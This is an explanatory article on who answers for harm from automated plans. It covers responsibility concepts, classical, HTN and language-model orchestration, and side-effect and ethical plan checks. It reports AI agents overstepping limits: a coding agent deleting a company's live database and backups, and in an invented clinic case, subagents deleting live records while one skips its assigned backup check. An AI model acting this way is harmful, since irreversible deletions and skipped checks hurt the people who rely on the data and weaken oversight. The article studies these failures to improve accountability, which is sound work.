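# Who Is Accountable When Automated Plans Cause Harm: Responsibility in AI Planning and Task Decomposition

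## What an automated plan is, and what it means to answer for one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning system, or planner, takes a description of the current state, a goal, and a list of available actions, including what each action requires and changes. It produces a plan, which is a set of at least partly ordered actions meant to turn the current state into one where the goal holds. A plan for a delivery van might have the driver load the parcels before setting off but leave open which of two nearby streets to visit first.

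Logistics adopted such systems early. In 1991 the US military introduced DART, a program for scheduling the transport of supplies and personnel. Warehouses now use planners too. *Late Autumn* (2026), a paper on warehouse robots, describes software that must repeatedly assign tasks to robots and find paths on which none of them collide. Computing the best set of paths takes too long for a large fleet, so operators use faster planners whose paths are good but may not be the best.

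Automated planners also direct single robots. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes that an AI system had planned. According to NASA, engineers gave Anthropic's Claude models orbital images and slope data, and the models generated the waypoints, the fixed spots where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose these waypoints. Before sending any commands, the engineers simulated the drive on a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables.

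The plans that matter most here come from software agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that act inside other programs by editing files, making payments or changing records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. To qualify, an agent had to break complex goals into subgoals, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer. For six of the 30, a new email or a database change can start the work, and no human takes part while it runs, so nobody does what the rover's engineers did.

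Many of these systems divide the work among AI agents. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a request into subtasks and gives them to other agents, called subagents, to carry out. Splitting tasks is an old idea in planning. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, for example, uses rules to break large tasks into smaller ones. But Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever delegates a subtask must also assign authority and responsibility, and so must settle who answers for the outcome. In their view, current systems mostly fail to do this.

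*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The user decides what the result should be, and the agent works out how to achieve it. The agent may change course and may recruit other agents to help.

### Four questions about responsibility

When a plan harms someone, people ask who is responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings, and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made up a story to separate them. Karin Boxer quotes it in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Courts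 held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which is a claim only about causes, because a storm can't be held liable.

In Hart's story, every meaning of "responsible" applies to the same man, but in an accident with several parties, the meanings can apply to different ones. It therefore helps to ask four questions separately: who caused the harm, who is morally to blame, who must explain it, and who must pay.

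Causation concerns only the chain of events. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on Hart's distinctions and hold that an actor is causally responsible for an outcome if the actor was *a* cause of it, however minor. They suggest testing whether the act was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that was enough to bring the harm about but would not have been enough without the act. Most accidents have many causes by this test, and software can be one of them.

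According to Porter and colleagues, blame also requires that the person could in practice have chosen otherwise (control) and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow (knowledge). Others may rightly resent or punish the person only if he or she also failed to meet a moral duty or to show the care that people generally owe each other.

Accountability, in the sense that matters for governing AI, is the duty to explain and justify an action to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for deserving blame.) The duty to explain depends on a person's or an organisation's role. Hart calls the duties that come with a position role-responsibility, and explaining is often one of them. A school head may owe parents an explanation for something she neither did nor could have foreseen. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022),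 a paper on human-AI military teams, follows the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI in treating responsibility as a relation between parties, so one should always ask to whom an agent is responsible.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to suffer a penalty for it, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. The usual example is an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that this vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution from the party that bears it. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two claims are compatible because somebody must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the party held liable.

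Different parties can be responsible for the same accident in different ways. Suppose that a nurse in England sets an infusion pump correctly and the pump delivers ten times the dose. A technician from an outside maintenance firm had certified the pump without inspecting it. The nurse helped cause the injury by starting the pump, but could not have known about the fault. The blame belongs to the technician. The hospital must explain what happened, under a duty of candour that England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, sets out in CQC's *Regulation 20*. A provider must be open about what happened and apologise regardless of fault, and the apology does not admit liability. The compensation may well come from the maintenance firm, as the technician's employer.

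An AI system can be the answer to only one of them. It can cause harm, and it can have a task, but Porter and colleagues report that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and that the dominant view in philosophy denies that they are moral agents. Their own reason is that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise. The word "autonomous" obscures this. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) observes that engineers use it for software that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. When a company attributes a deletion to its "autonomous agent", only the engineers' meaning applies, and people still chose the agent's permissions, training and deployment. People and organisations therefore have to take the blame, explain what happened and pay for the harm, if anyone does. It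 is disputed whether some harms leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

### The clinic case

The following case is invented, including the two companies in it.

1. The administrator of a clinic asks an AI agent to cut the clinic's storage costs by 30 per cent.
2. The agent is an orchestrator. It splits the request into subtasks for three subagents, A, B and C.
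3. Subagent A marks storage that nobody uses. It wrongly marks the live appointment database.
4. Subagent B has the task of checking that backups exist. It skips the check. The appointment database has no backup.
5. The administrator approves the list.
6. Subagent C deletes everything on the list.

The clinic no longer knows who is due to come in or when, and patients miss treatment.

A company called Planwright developed the orchestrator and supplies B and C along with it. A separate company, Storesift, supplies A.

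Developers build an AI system, deployers put it to work, and users give it a task. Planwright and Storesift are developers, the clinic is the deployer, and the administrator is the user. The patients are what Reed and colleagues call recipients, who experience the system's action but had no part in producing it.

These labels vary across the legal literature. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is what most people would call the developer, and the "deployer" is the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts someone else's model to a particular use. The same clinic is therefore a deployer under the Act and a user in their paper.

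The case is simpler than most real ones because it has no separate model provider. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and most of the companies selling them did not build the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act therefore distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer. A real Planwright would probably involve a model provider with its own knowledge and duties.

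Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway. Railway's system let the same command wipe the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also lists lost reservations and customer records. Four companies were involved (the model's maker, the agent's maker, the cloud provider and PocketOS itself), but the people whose reservations disappeared had dealt, at most, with a rental firm.

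Asking who caused the harm rules out few candidates in the clinic case. If a failed backup check would have stopped the deletion, then A's marking, B's omission, the administrator's approval and C's deletion were all causes, because the database would have survived if any one of them had not happened. The clinic owes its patients an explanation regardless, because it undertook to treat them. It is much harder to say who deserves blame and who must pay, in large part because of how the orchestrator divided the work.

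### Why splitting a task makes the question harder

If one employee had decided to save money, chosen the database and deleted it, the inquiry would probably place the blame on that employee, much as it did on Hart's captain. Blame depends on what a person could foresee and control, and when several parties share a task, each may have foreseen little of the outcome and had even less control over it.

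The administrator chose the goal, a 30 per cent saving, but not the steps, and was involved again only to approve a list. The request did not mention deletion, and administrators know that a clinic cannot run without its appointments.

The orchestrator chose the steps, and Planwright had designed it to do so for customers in general. Planwright had no reason to know what this clinic kept in its storage or which parts were in daily use. *Regulating AI Agents* makes a similar point about model providers, who cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. Staufer and colleagues found the same division in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. The platform and the business each contribute to the finished agent, and neither can fully control or see what the other contributed. A business that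 wants to know more will often find no public information, as the researchers did for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in the index.

Tomašev and colleagues describe how a mistake spreads when A instructs B, B instructs C, and C acts on those instructions. Current AI agents tend to carry out any request that does not plainly break a rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain without any agent objecting. They recommend that agents stop and query ambiguous requests, and that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, have stricter limits than tasks like drafting an email.

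Some risks also arise only from the way parts work together. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation using AI may be unaware of a danger in it: a supplier knew about the danger but did not disclose it, the supplier did not know either, or the danger arose only when the suppliers' products worked together. The clinic's loss fits the third. A marked the wrong files and B skipped its check, and neither mistake would have done damage alone. Storesift could have tested A for months and measured exactly how often it marks the wrong files without learning that B sometimes skips its check.

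The clinic had three subagents, but Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center expects a single request to spread across thousands of them, making it hard for anyone to reconstruct who decided what (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

Human decisions are easy to find in the clinic's case. Somebody gave C the power to delete live data, and somebody designed a sequence in which C could go ahead without a result from B. Medsker and Virmani therefore conclude too quickly that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's". But to see the danger, someone would have had to know what the clinic needed, how A selects storage to mark, and what C would do with an approved list. The administrator knew the first, Storesift the second, and Planwright the third.

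## How a planning system turns a goal into actions, and whose decisions enter

People and programs made the decisions behind the clinic's loss at different times, some long before the administrator typed a request. Those decisions depend on how the system plans. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. An HTN planner splits tasks using rules that someone wrote beforehand. A language-model orchestrator splits the task itself, in words or code, when the request arrives.

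To compare them, suppose that most of the clinic's bill comes from two data stores, a collection of old scans and the live appointment database. Moving either one off the expensive fast storage would save 30 per cent.

### Classical planning

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts, and every fact outside the set counts as false. The usual notation, STRIPS, goes back to a planner of 1971. As Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define it in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), a STRIPS problem has four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

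- F is the list of facts that can be true or false.
- I is the set of facts that are true at the start.
- A is the set of available actions.
- G is the set of facts that must be true at the end.

Each action *a* has a list Pre(*a*) of preconditions, a list Add(*a*) of facts it makes true, and a list Del(*a*) of facts it makes false. The planner may use *a* in a state *s* only if *s* contains every fact in Pre(*a*). The new state is then (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing all of G.

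For the clinic, somebody might write these three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| delete(appointments) | stored(appointments) | target-met | stored(appointments) |
| copy(scans) | stored(scans) | archived(scans) | nothing |
| remove-original(scans) | stored(scans), archived(scans) | target-met | stored(scans) |

The clinic starts with both stores, and the goal is target-met. A simple planner tries every one-action sequence first, then every two-action sequence, and so on. Only two actions are possible at the start. Copying the scans does not meet the target, but deleting the appointments does, so the planner returns a one-step plan to delete the appointment database.

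By the definition above, this plan is correct, and no shorter one exists. If somebody added stored(appointments) to the goal, it would no longer be a plan, and the planner would have to copy the scans and remove the originals.

The administrator chose the saving. Another person, the modeller, turned it into the fact target-met, decided which other facts the description would contain, and wrote down what each action requires and changes. The modeller also decided to rank plans by their number of steps, which left the program only to search for a plan.

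### HTN planning

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from a task to perform. HTN programs existed for years before anyone described precisely what they did. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defines a primitive task as one that a single action can carry out. A compound task has to be split, and a method gives one way to split it. A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order and on what must be true before, between or after them.

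Achieving a goal can differ from performing a task. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it does not perform the task of building one. A round trip to New York is a task that is hard to describe as a goal, because it ends in the state where it began.

The author of a method can also rule plans out. Suppose someone without a driving licence wants to get to New York. A classical planner might propose learning to drive. An HTN planner accepts only plans that it can derive from its methods, so if the author makes the method for driving there apply only to people who already have a licence, the planner will never propose driving lessons.

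Nau, Au and colleagues (2011), in *SHOP2*, describe a planner that won an award at the International Planning Competition of 2002. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Choose a task that no other remaining task has to precede.
2. If the task is primitive, find an action that performs it and whose preconditions hold in the current state. Add the action to the plan and update the state.
3. If the task is compound, find the methods for it whose preconditions hold in the current state. Choose one, and replace the task with the method's subtasks.
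4. If no action or method fits, go back to the last choice and try another option (backtracking).
5. Stop when no tasks remain.

SHOP2 plans tasks in the order in which someone will later carry them out, so it can work out the state at every step.

Now take the compound task "cut storage cost" and give it two methods.

- *Archive*: use this if nobody has opened store x for a year and the archive has room. Copy x to the archive, compare the copy with the original, then remove the original.
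- *Delete*: use this if x carries the mark "unused". Confirm that x has a backup, then delete x.

All five subtasks are primitive. The action that confirms a backup requires, as a precondition, that the state list a backup. Subagent A has wrongly marked the appointment database as unused, and the state lists no backup for the appointments. Nobody has opened the scans for a year, and the archive has room.

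Both methods apply. Suppose the planner tries *delete* first, with the appointment database as x. It replaces "cut storage cost" with two subtasks, confirming the backup and deleting the database. This branch fails because the first subtask needs a backup in the state and there is none. A marked no other store, so the planner backtracks and tries *archive*, with the scans as x. Copying, comparing and removing are all possible in turn, and no tasks remain after them, so the plan consists of those three actions and the appointments are kept despite A's mistake.

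If subagent B had falsely recorded that a backup existed, without checking, *delete* would have gone through and the data would have been lost. Trying *archive* first might not have prevented this. SHOP2 adds up the costs of the actions in a plan, and each action costs 1 unless the modeller sets another figure. Deleting would cost 2 and archiving 3, so a search for the lowest-cost plan would choose deletion. An investigator would then need to look at A's mark, B's entry, and a cost measure that gives no weight to losing data.

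### What an HTN planner can and cannot guarantee

Nau and colleagues report a proof that SHOP2 is sound and complete for a large set of problems, meaning that it will produce a correct solution if its methods and actions can produce one. The proof assumes that the domain description is right. In the 2000 planning competition, the team behind SHOP, SHOP2's predecessor, wrote the domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of them, though they could say which lines were wrong. SHOP returned wrong solutions to some of the problems, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translates the competition's official action descriptions, then added methods by hand to this correct starting point.

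An HTN planner may also never finish. Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable for unrestricted HTN planning, meaning that no program can determine for every problem whether it has a plan. Plan existence is still semi-decidable, so a program can be guaranteed to find a plan if there is one, but it will run forever on some problems that have none.

The proof starts from a question already known to be undecidable, whether two context-free grammars (sets of rules for building strings of symbols) can produce the same string. Erol and colleagues turn each grammar into a compound task, using methods for the grammar's rules and primitive tasks for the symbols in its finished strings. The two tasks must take turns, with an action from one writing a symbol and an action from the other matching it. A plan exists exactly when the grammars have a string in common, so a program that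 could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide the question about grammars.

Classical planning over a finite list of facts avoids the problem. If a plan passes through the same state twice, the planner can cut out everything in between, which leaves a finite number of plans to examine. An HTN planner can't always do this, because a task may require passing through the same state many times.

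Some restrictions on the methods make the question decidable again, such as forbidding any task from leading back to itself through a chain of methods. The clinic's two methods meet this restriction because they contain only primitive tasks. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that the question is also decidable if the planner can insert tasks that no method calls for. This complicates accountability, because some actions in the plan may then not come from any method's author.

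In practice, people limit how long a planner searches. SHOP2, for example, lets its user set a time limit when it searches for the lowest-cost plan, and it returns the best plan it has found when the time runs out. The user's choice of limit can therefore result in a worse plan than the same planner would have found with more time.

### Language-model orchestrators

An orchestrator built on a language model takes a request in ordinary language and generates the subtasks, without needing a list of facts or a library of methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this design for open-ended work, such as reorganising a large body of code, where no programmer could list the subtasks in advance.

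Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the process for a product that answers research questions. A lead agent analyses the question, saves a plan, and creates subagents that search in parallel. It then reads their results and decides whether to create more. For each subagent it writes a brief, which should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Early briefs were too short. When the lead agent told subagents to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

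Some orchestrators also design the subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a new subagent as a tuple (r, m, τ, c), consisting of its role, the model it runs on, the tools it may use, and the context or instructions it receives. In the clinic, Planwright built C in advance, but in a swarm of this kind, the orchestrator would have created C during the run and decided whether C needed a tool that deletes data.

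How well the orchestrator does this greatly affects the result. Gao and colleagues let ten models orchestrate the same eight kinds of task, with the same tools and the same pool of models for subagents. The orchestrators could not do any of the work themselves. Average scores ranged from 25 out of 100 for a small Qwen model to 50 for GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. Another language model graded the process, and the orchestrators did worst at combining the subagents' results. The clinic's orchestrator also failed at this step when it passed A's list to the administrator although B had reported no check.

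An orchestrator may never work directly with the data its plan affects. In *AOrchestra* (2026), it has only two tools, one for delegating and one for finishing. Its information about the world comes from the subagents' summaries, files and error messages.

These systems often have no explicit action model. The closest equivalent is the text describing each tool, and Anthropic found that a bad description can send an agent down a completely wrong path. In the HTN version of the clinic's case, a program compared a precondition with the state and blocked the deletion because the backup was missing. In the orchestrated version, "check that backups exist" is a sentence in B's brief. If B ignores it, nothing stops C unless a programmer has built a safeguard.

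*Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) describes a design in which developers write the conditions that govern how the work is divided, such as whether an earlier step finished and whether its output passed validation. The language model handles only single, bounded judgments. With one such condition, Planwright could have kept C from starting until B returned a valid result.

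Orchestrators can also write such control logic themselves. In 2026 Anthropic added a feature to its coding agent, Claude Code, that lets the model write a script for the task, which then creates and directs the subagents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that when one agent plans and executes a long task alone, it repeatedly summarises its own work, and instructions of the form "don't do X" can get lost in the process. Using separate subagents with narrow goals reduces this problem.

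According to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one script can run dozens to hundreds of agents. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases before each run and offers the script to read. In automatic mode, it asks only at the first launch, and if the user's settings bypass permissions, the run starts immediately. So a setting determines whether anyone sees the plan beforehand, and a user who is prompted can still approve it without opening the script.

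### Who decides what

The table below lists the decisions that fix a plan and who usually makes them.

| Decision | Classical planner | HTN planner | Language-model orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Goal | The user chooses it, and the modeller writes it as facts | The user names a task that the modeller has defined | The user writes a request, and the orchestrator interprets it |
| State description | The modeller chooses which facts exist; people or programs fill them in | As for a classical planner | The orchestrator gathers it from files, tools and subagents' reports |
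| Action model | The modeller | The modeller | Often nobody; tool developers write descriptions |
| Methods | None | The modeller, or a program that learns them from data | The orchestrator, under the influence of its developer's prompts and training |
| Cost measure | The modeller | The modeller | The developer, through training and prompts; the user may set a budget |
| Choice among methods or plans | The search program | The search program, in an order that the modeller can influence | The orchestrator |
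| Assignment to agents | The modeller, by stating who can perform which action | As for a classical planner | The orchestrator or a separate matching program, from the agents that developers and deployers supply |

For the clinic, the last column assigns most of the decisions to the orchestrator, which cannot be held accountable for them. Planwright still influences those decisions indirectly. Anthropic, for example, added rules to its lead agent's prompt about how many subagents to create for a question, after early versions had created 50 for simple ones. A developer can also use training to shape how the orchestrator splits tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its model Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well. The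 scoring included a penalty for splits that only looked parallel. Moonshot's staff chose the reward but did not write the splits themselves. The company reports runs with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps.

When an HTN plan causes harm, an investigator can trace each action to the method that called for it, and the method to its author. Nau and colleagues compare methods to standard operating procedures, and an author can explain why a procedure for *delete* requires a backup, or why it does not check whether anyone opened the database this morning. There may be nobody to ask after a harmful run by an orchestrator, because no person wrote the decomposition or saw it before it ran.

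The contrast has limits. Writing an HTN domain takes a lot of time, and *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) lists several techniques for learning methods from data. Learned methods have no author in the same sense. Even someone who wrote a method by hand may never have imagined the combination in which the planner used it. An orchestrator's split also leaves text, sometimes a whole script, that people can read afterwards.

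A script shows what the orchestrator did, but not anyone's reasons for it. Running the orchestrator again may not help either, because Anthropic found that its agents behaved differently from run to run on identical prompts. SHOP2, by contrast, searches its options systematically, so the same inputs should give the same plan. If one model both splits the task and picks the workers, it is also hard to tell which choice went wrong. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates the two for training, because a failed result does not show whether the fault lay in the split or in how the agents worked together. Its planner divides the task using only the request, and a separate program then chooses the agents.

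The people who can answer for an orchestrated plan are therefore mostly those who decided on the orchestrator's prompt, training or tools, or whether a person must approve a plan before it runs. They cannot give the same kind of answer as a method's author. Planwright can explain why its orchestrator is allowed to delete data, but probably not why the orchestrator's plan that day used deletion to save 30 per cent.

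### How a correct plan can still do harm

If its model is right, a planner guarantees that the goal will hold at the end, but it guarantees nothing about facts left out of both the goal and the model. In the one-step plan above, the clinic lost its appointments even though the program made no mistake.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and soaks pedestrians. This is the best way to drive if the car's model counts only travel time. Problems can also arise when the objective is reasonable. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Everyone wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but nobody had programmed in the fact that a car can startle a bird by edging forward.

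Blaming a designer for every omission of this kind would be unfair. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that no one can foresee all of a system's side effects, partly because people use it in places where nobody tested it, and partly because users differ in what they mind. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a danger that became known only once people in Asia were using the machines. Many side effects are also hard to notice because they don't interfere with the task, as in the clinic, where the storage bill would still have fallen by the requested 30 per cent.

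The simplest protection is to specify what must not happen, though this covers only the harms somebody thought to specify. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planners that must keep a stated condition false throughout the plan. This is stricter than adding a fact to the goal, because a goal has to hold only at the end. If the goal included keeping the appointments, a plan could delete them on Monday, restore them on Friday and still satisfy it, leaving patients without treatment for a week.

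Klassen and colleagues look for protection that does not require naming each fact. They define three kinds of side effect, which the clinic example can illustrate.

- A *fluent side effect* is any fact that the plan changes although the goal did not ask for the change ("fluent" is the technical word for a fact that can change). After the deletion, stored(appointments) is false.
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards. The receptionist can no longer tell tomorrow's patients when to come.
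- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's usual way of reaching a goal stops working, even if a different way remains. If the clinic had kept paper copies, the receptionist could still find the times, but not by looking them up on the screen.

To find a plan with few goal side effects, someone lists pairs of a goal Ĝ and an agent *i* who might want it, and gives each pair a weight *w*(Ĝ, *i*). Each plan's score is the sum of the weights of the pairs whose agent can no longer reach the goal, and the best plan has the lowest score.

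Klassen and colleagues compute such plans by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. For fluent side effects, the rewritten problem continues after the original goal holds, and the planner must then tick off every fact outside the goal, at a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The lowest-cost plan therefore changes the fewest of these facts. For goal side effects, the rewritten problem saves a copy of the final state and lets each listed agent try to reach its goal from there. If the planner has to record a goal as lost, the rewritten problem adds that goal's weight to the plan's cost.

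The team tested this on 12 small problems. In one, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it crosses, and a beaver and a raccoon will not step on oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' goals. A plan that minimised changed facts changed 13 and still blocked all three goals. A plan that minimised goal side effects blocked only one.

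Ordinary plans blocked somebody's goal in five of the 12 problems. Minimising goal side effects removed all the blocked goals in four of these, and one goal remained blocked in the truck problem. Minimising changed facts was less dependable, which makes it a poor substitute for finding out who needs what. In a problem about robots painting floor tiles, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

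All the careful plans took at least ten times as long to compute as ordinary ones. The longest took under four minutes, but the problems were tiny. Adding irrelevant objects to one of them raised the total time for protecting goals from about 17 seconds to 102 seconds.

Somebody still has to write the list of goals and weights, and the planner may do more damage to goals missing from it, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. Their planners also need a model that includes the right facts. A planner cannot avoid breaking a vase if its model cannot represent that a vase is broken. People who write a model by hand for one purpose tend to leave such facts out. A related paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argues that incomplete goals may become a serious issue for future symbolic planners.

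A language model, when prompted, can usually identify that a clinic needs its appointments, which many hand-written models could not represent. But a developer has to add a step, such as an ethical check before the plan runs, to ensure that an orchestrator tests its plan against that information.

A system can also learn about side effects after deployment. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study agents that lack information about which of their actions do harm. The agent collects feedback, estimates a penalty for each action in each situation, and plans again. The task still takes priority, but the user sets a slack, the largest loss on the main task that they will accept to reduce side effects. If archiving the scans saved only 25 per cent, a slack of five percentage points would allow the clinic's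 planner to choose archiving over deleting the appointments.

When harmless plans exist, the program can calculate the slack needed to avoid all side effects. This is the difference in value between the best plan with every action allowed and the best plan without the harmful actions. In tests with a simulated box-pushing robot and a simulated car, 500 random questions to a simulated human were enough to greatly reduce the harm.

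This method would be the wrong choice for a live medical database. It ranks the task above avoiding harm, so Saisubramanian and colleagues designed it for effects that are unwelcome but tolerable, such as a dirty rug. They also note that people struggle to approve or reject single actions, because one action shows little of what the agent is doing overall. The clinic's administrator had the same difficulty with a list of items to delete.

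If an agent cannot learn, the people around it can change its surroundings instead, for example by moving the rug. At the clinic, that would mean putting the appointment database where C cannot reach it, which works regardless of how the plan was made.

What a system can learn from feedback also depends on which facts somebody chose to include in the state description. When the researchers removed the floor type from the box-pushing robot's description, the robot learned much less well because it could not tell the rug from the bare floor. If Planwright's system did not record which databases staff were using, the administrator could have rejected many deletions without the system learning which databases to leave alone.

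## Checking a plan for moral faults before it runs

People can reject a plan before its first action. If the planner used an action model, a program can help them by calculating the plan's outcome and testing it against an ethical principle written in logic. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines several such tests. These tests judge whole plans because an action that makes things worse for a while may be necessary for a much better outcome.

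The tests add only a number *u* for every action and every fact to a planning problem, and the modeller supplies these numbers along with the rest of the model. A negative number marks something as morally bad, zero as neutral, and a positive number as good. The value *u*(*s*) of a state *s* is the sum of the numbers of all facts that hold in it.

### Three tests

Take a plan with the actions *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁ that ends in the state *s*ₙ.

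- *Deontology*: the plan passes if *u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for each of its actions. No action may be bad in itself, whatever its results.
- *Utilitarianism*: the plan passes if *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every state *s*′ that the agent could have reached.
- *Do-no-harm*: the plan passes if every bad fact in *s*ₙ would still hold at the end after leaving out any subset of the plan's actions. If leaving some of them out would have avoided the harm, the plan caused it.

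The do-no-harm test checks subsets of a plan's actions because two actions can each be enough to cause the same harm. Suppose a plan deletes the appointment database and then closes the storage account that held it. If only one step is left out, the other still destroys the data, so the test must leave out both to show that the plan caused the harm.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, use a simpler condition, under which a plan caused a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This is quicker to check, but the verdicts can differ. If the database was already gone and the plan sent the delete command again, the plan would fail the simpler test but pass the original one, because skipping the command would not bring the data back.

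We can apply the three tests to the clinic example by adding the option of deleting the old scans without copying them. Suppose the modeller assigns a value of 0 to every action, −100 to losing the appointments, −1 to losing the scans, and +5 to meeting the savings target.

| Plan | Value of final state | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Delete the appointments | −95 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
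| Delete the scans (the archive is full) | +4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Move the scans to the archive (it has room) | +5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Deleting the appointments passes the deontological test only because this modeller regarded deletion as routine. If the modeller had assigned deletion a value of −1, the first two plans would fail. The third would still pass if the modeller treated removing the original scans, once copied, as a different and harmless action. The other two principles disagree about the scans because losing them is the best available result overall when the archive is full, but the plan still causes a loss.

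The do-no-harm test only removes actions, so it can't detect that a plan should have included another. If the appointments were on a failing disk, a plan that did nothing to rescue them would pass. Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a plan fails if any alternative plan would have avoided one of its harms. The plan that ignores the failing disk fails this test, but sometimes every other plan does too.

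In the trolley problem, a standard case in moral philosophy, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Whichever the bystander chooses, someone dies whom the other choice would have saved. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man in front of it. Many people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man, and one explanation is that the man's death is a means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

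Lindner and colleagues call a harmful fact a means if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would keep the plan from reaching its goal. Under the principle of double effect, a plan must pass the deontological test and use no harmful means. Its goal must include something good and nothing bad, and its final state must have a positive value.

Under this principle, the same deletion of the scans can pass or fail depending on how it is modeled. If the delete action lists the saving directly among its effects, crossing out the loss of the scans leaves the saving in place, so the loss is a side effect and the plan passes. If the model instead derives the saving from the scans no longer taking up space, the loss is a means and the plan fails.

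The tests also differ in how much computation they need. The deontological test, which allowed the deletion of the appointments, needs the least, because a program reads through the plan only once. The do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Trying every subset of a 30-action plan would take more than a billion checks. The double-effect test is equally hard. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete, as hard as classical planning, because the program has to confirm that no better state can be reached or that no less harmful plan exists.

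### Values in order of priority

Utilitarianism and do-no-harm, as defined here, depend only on the final state, so they don't count any harm that the plan repairs before it ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by writing values in temporal logic, which can express that something holds always (G) or at some point (F). A plan that loses the appointments and restores them a week later violates the value G stored(appointments).

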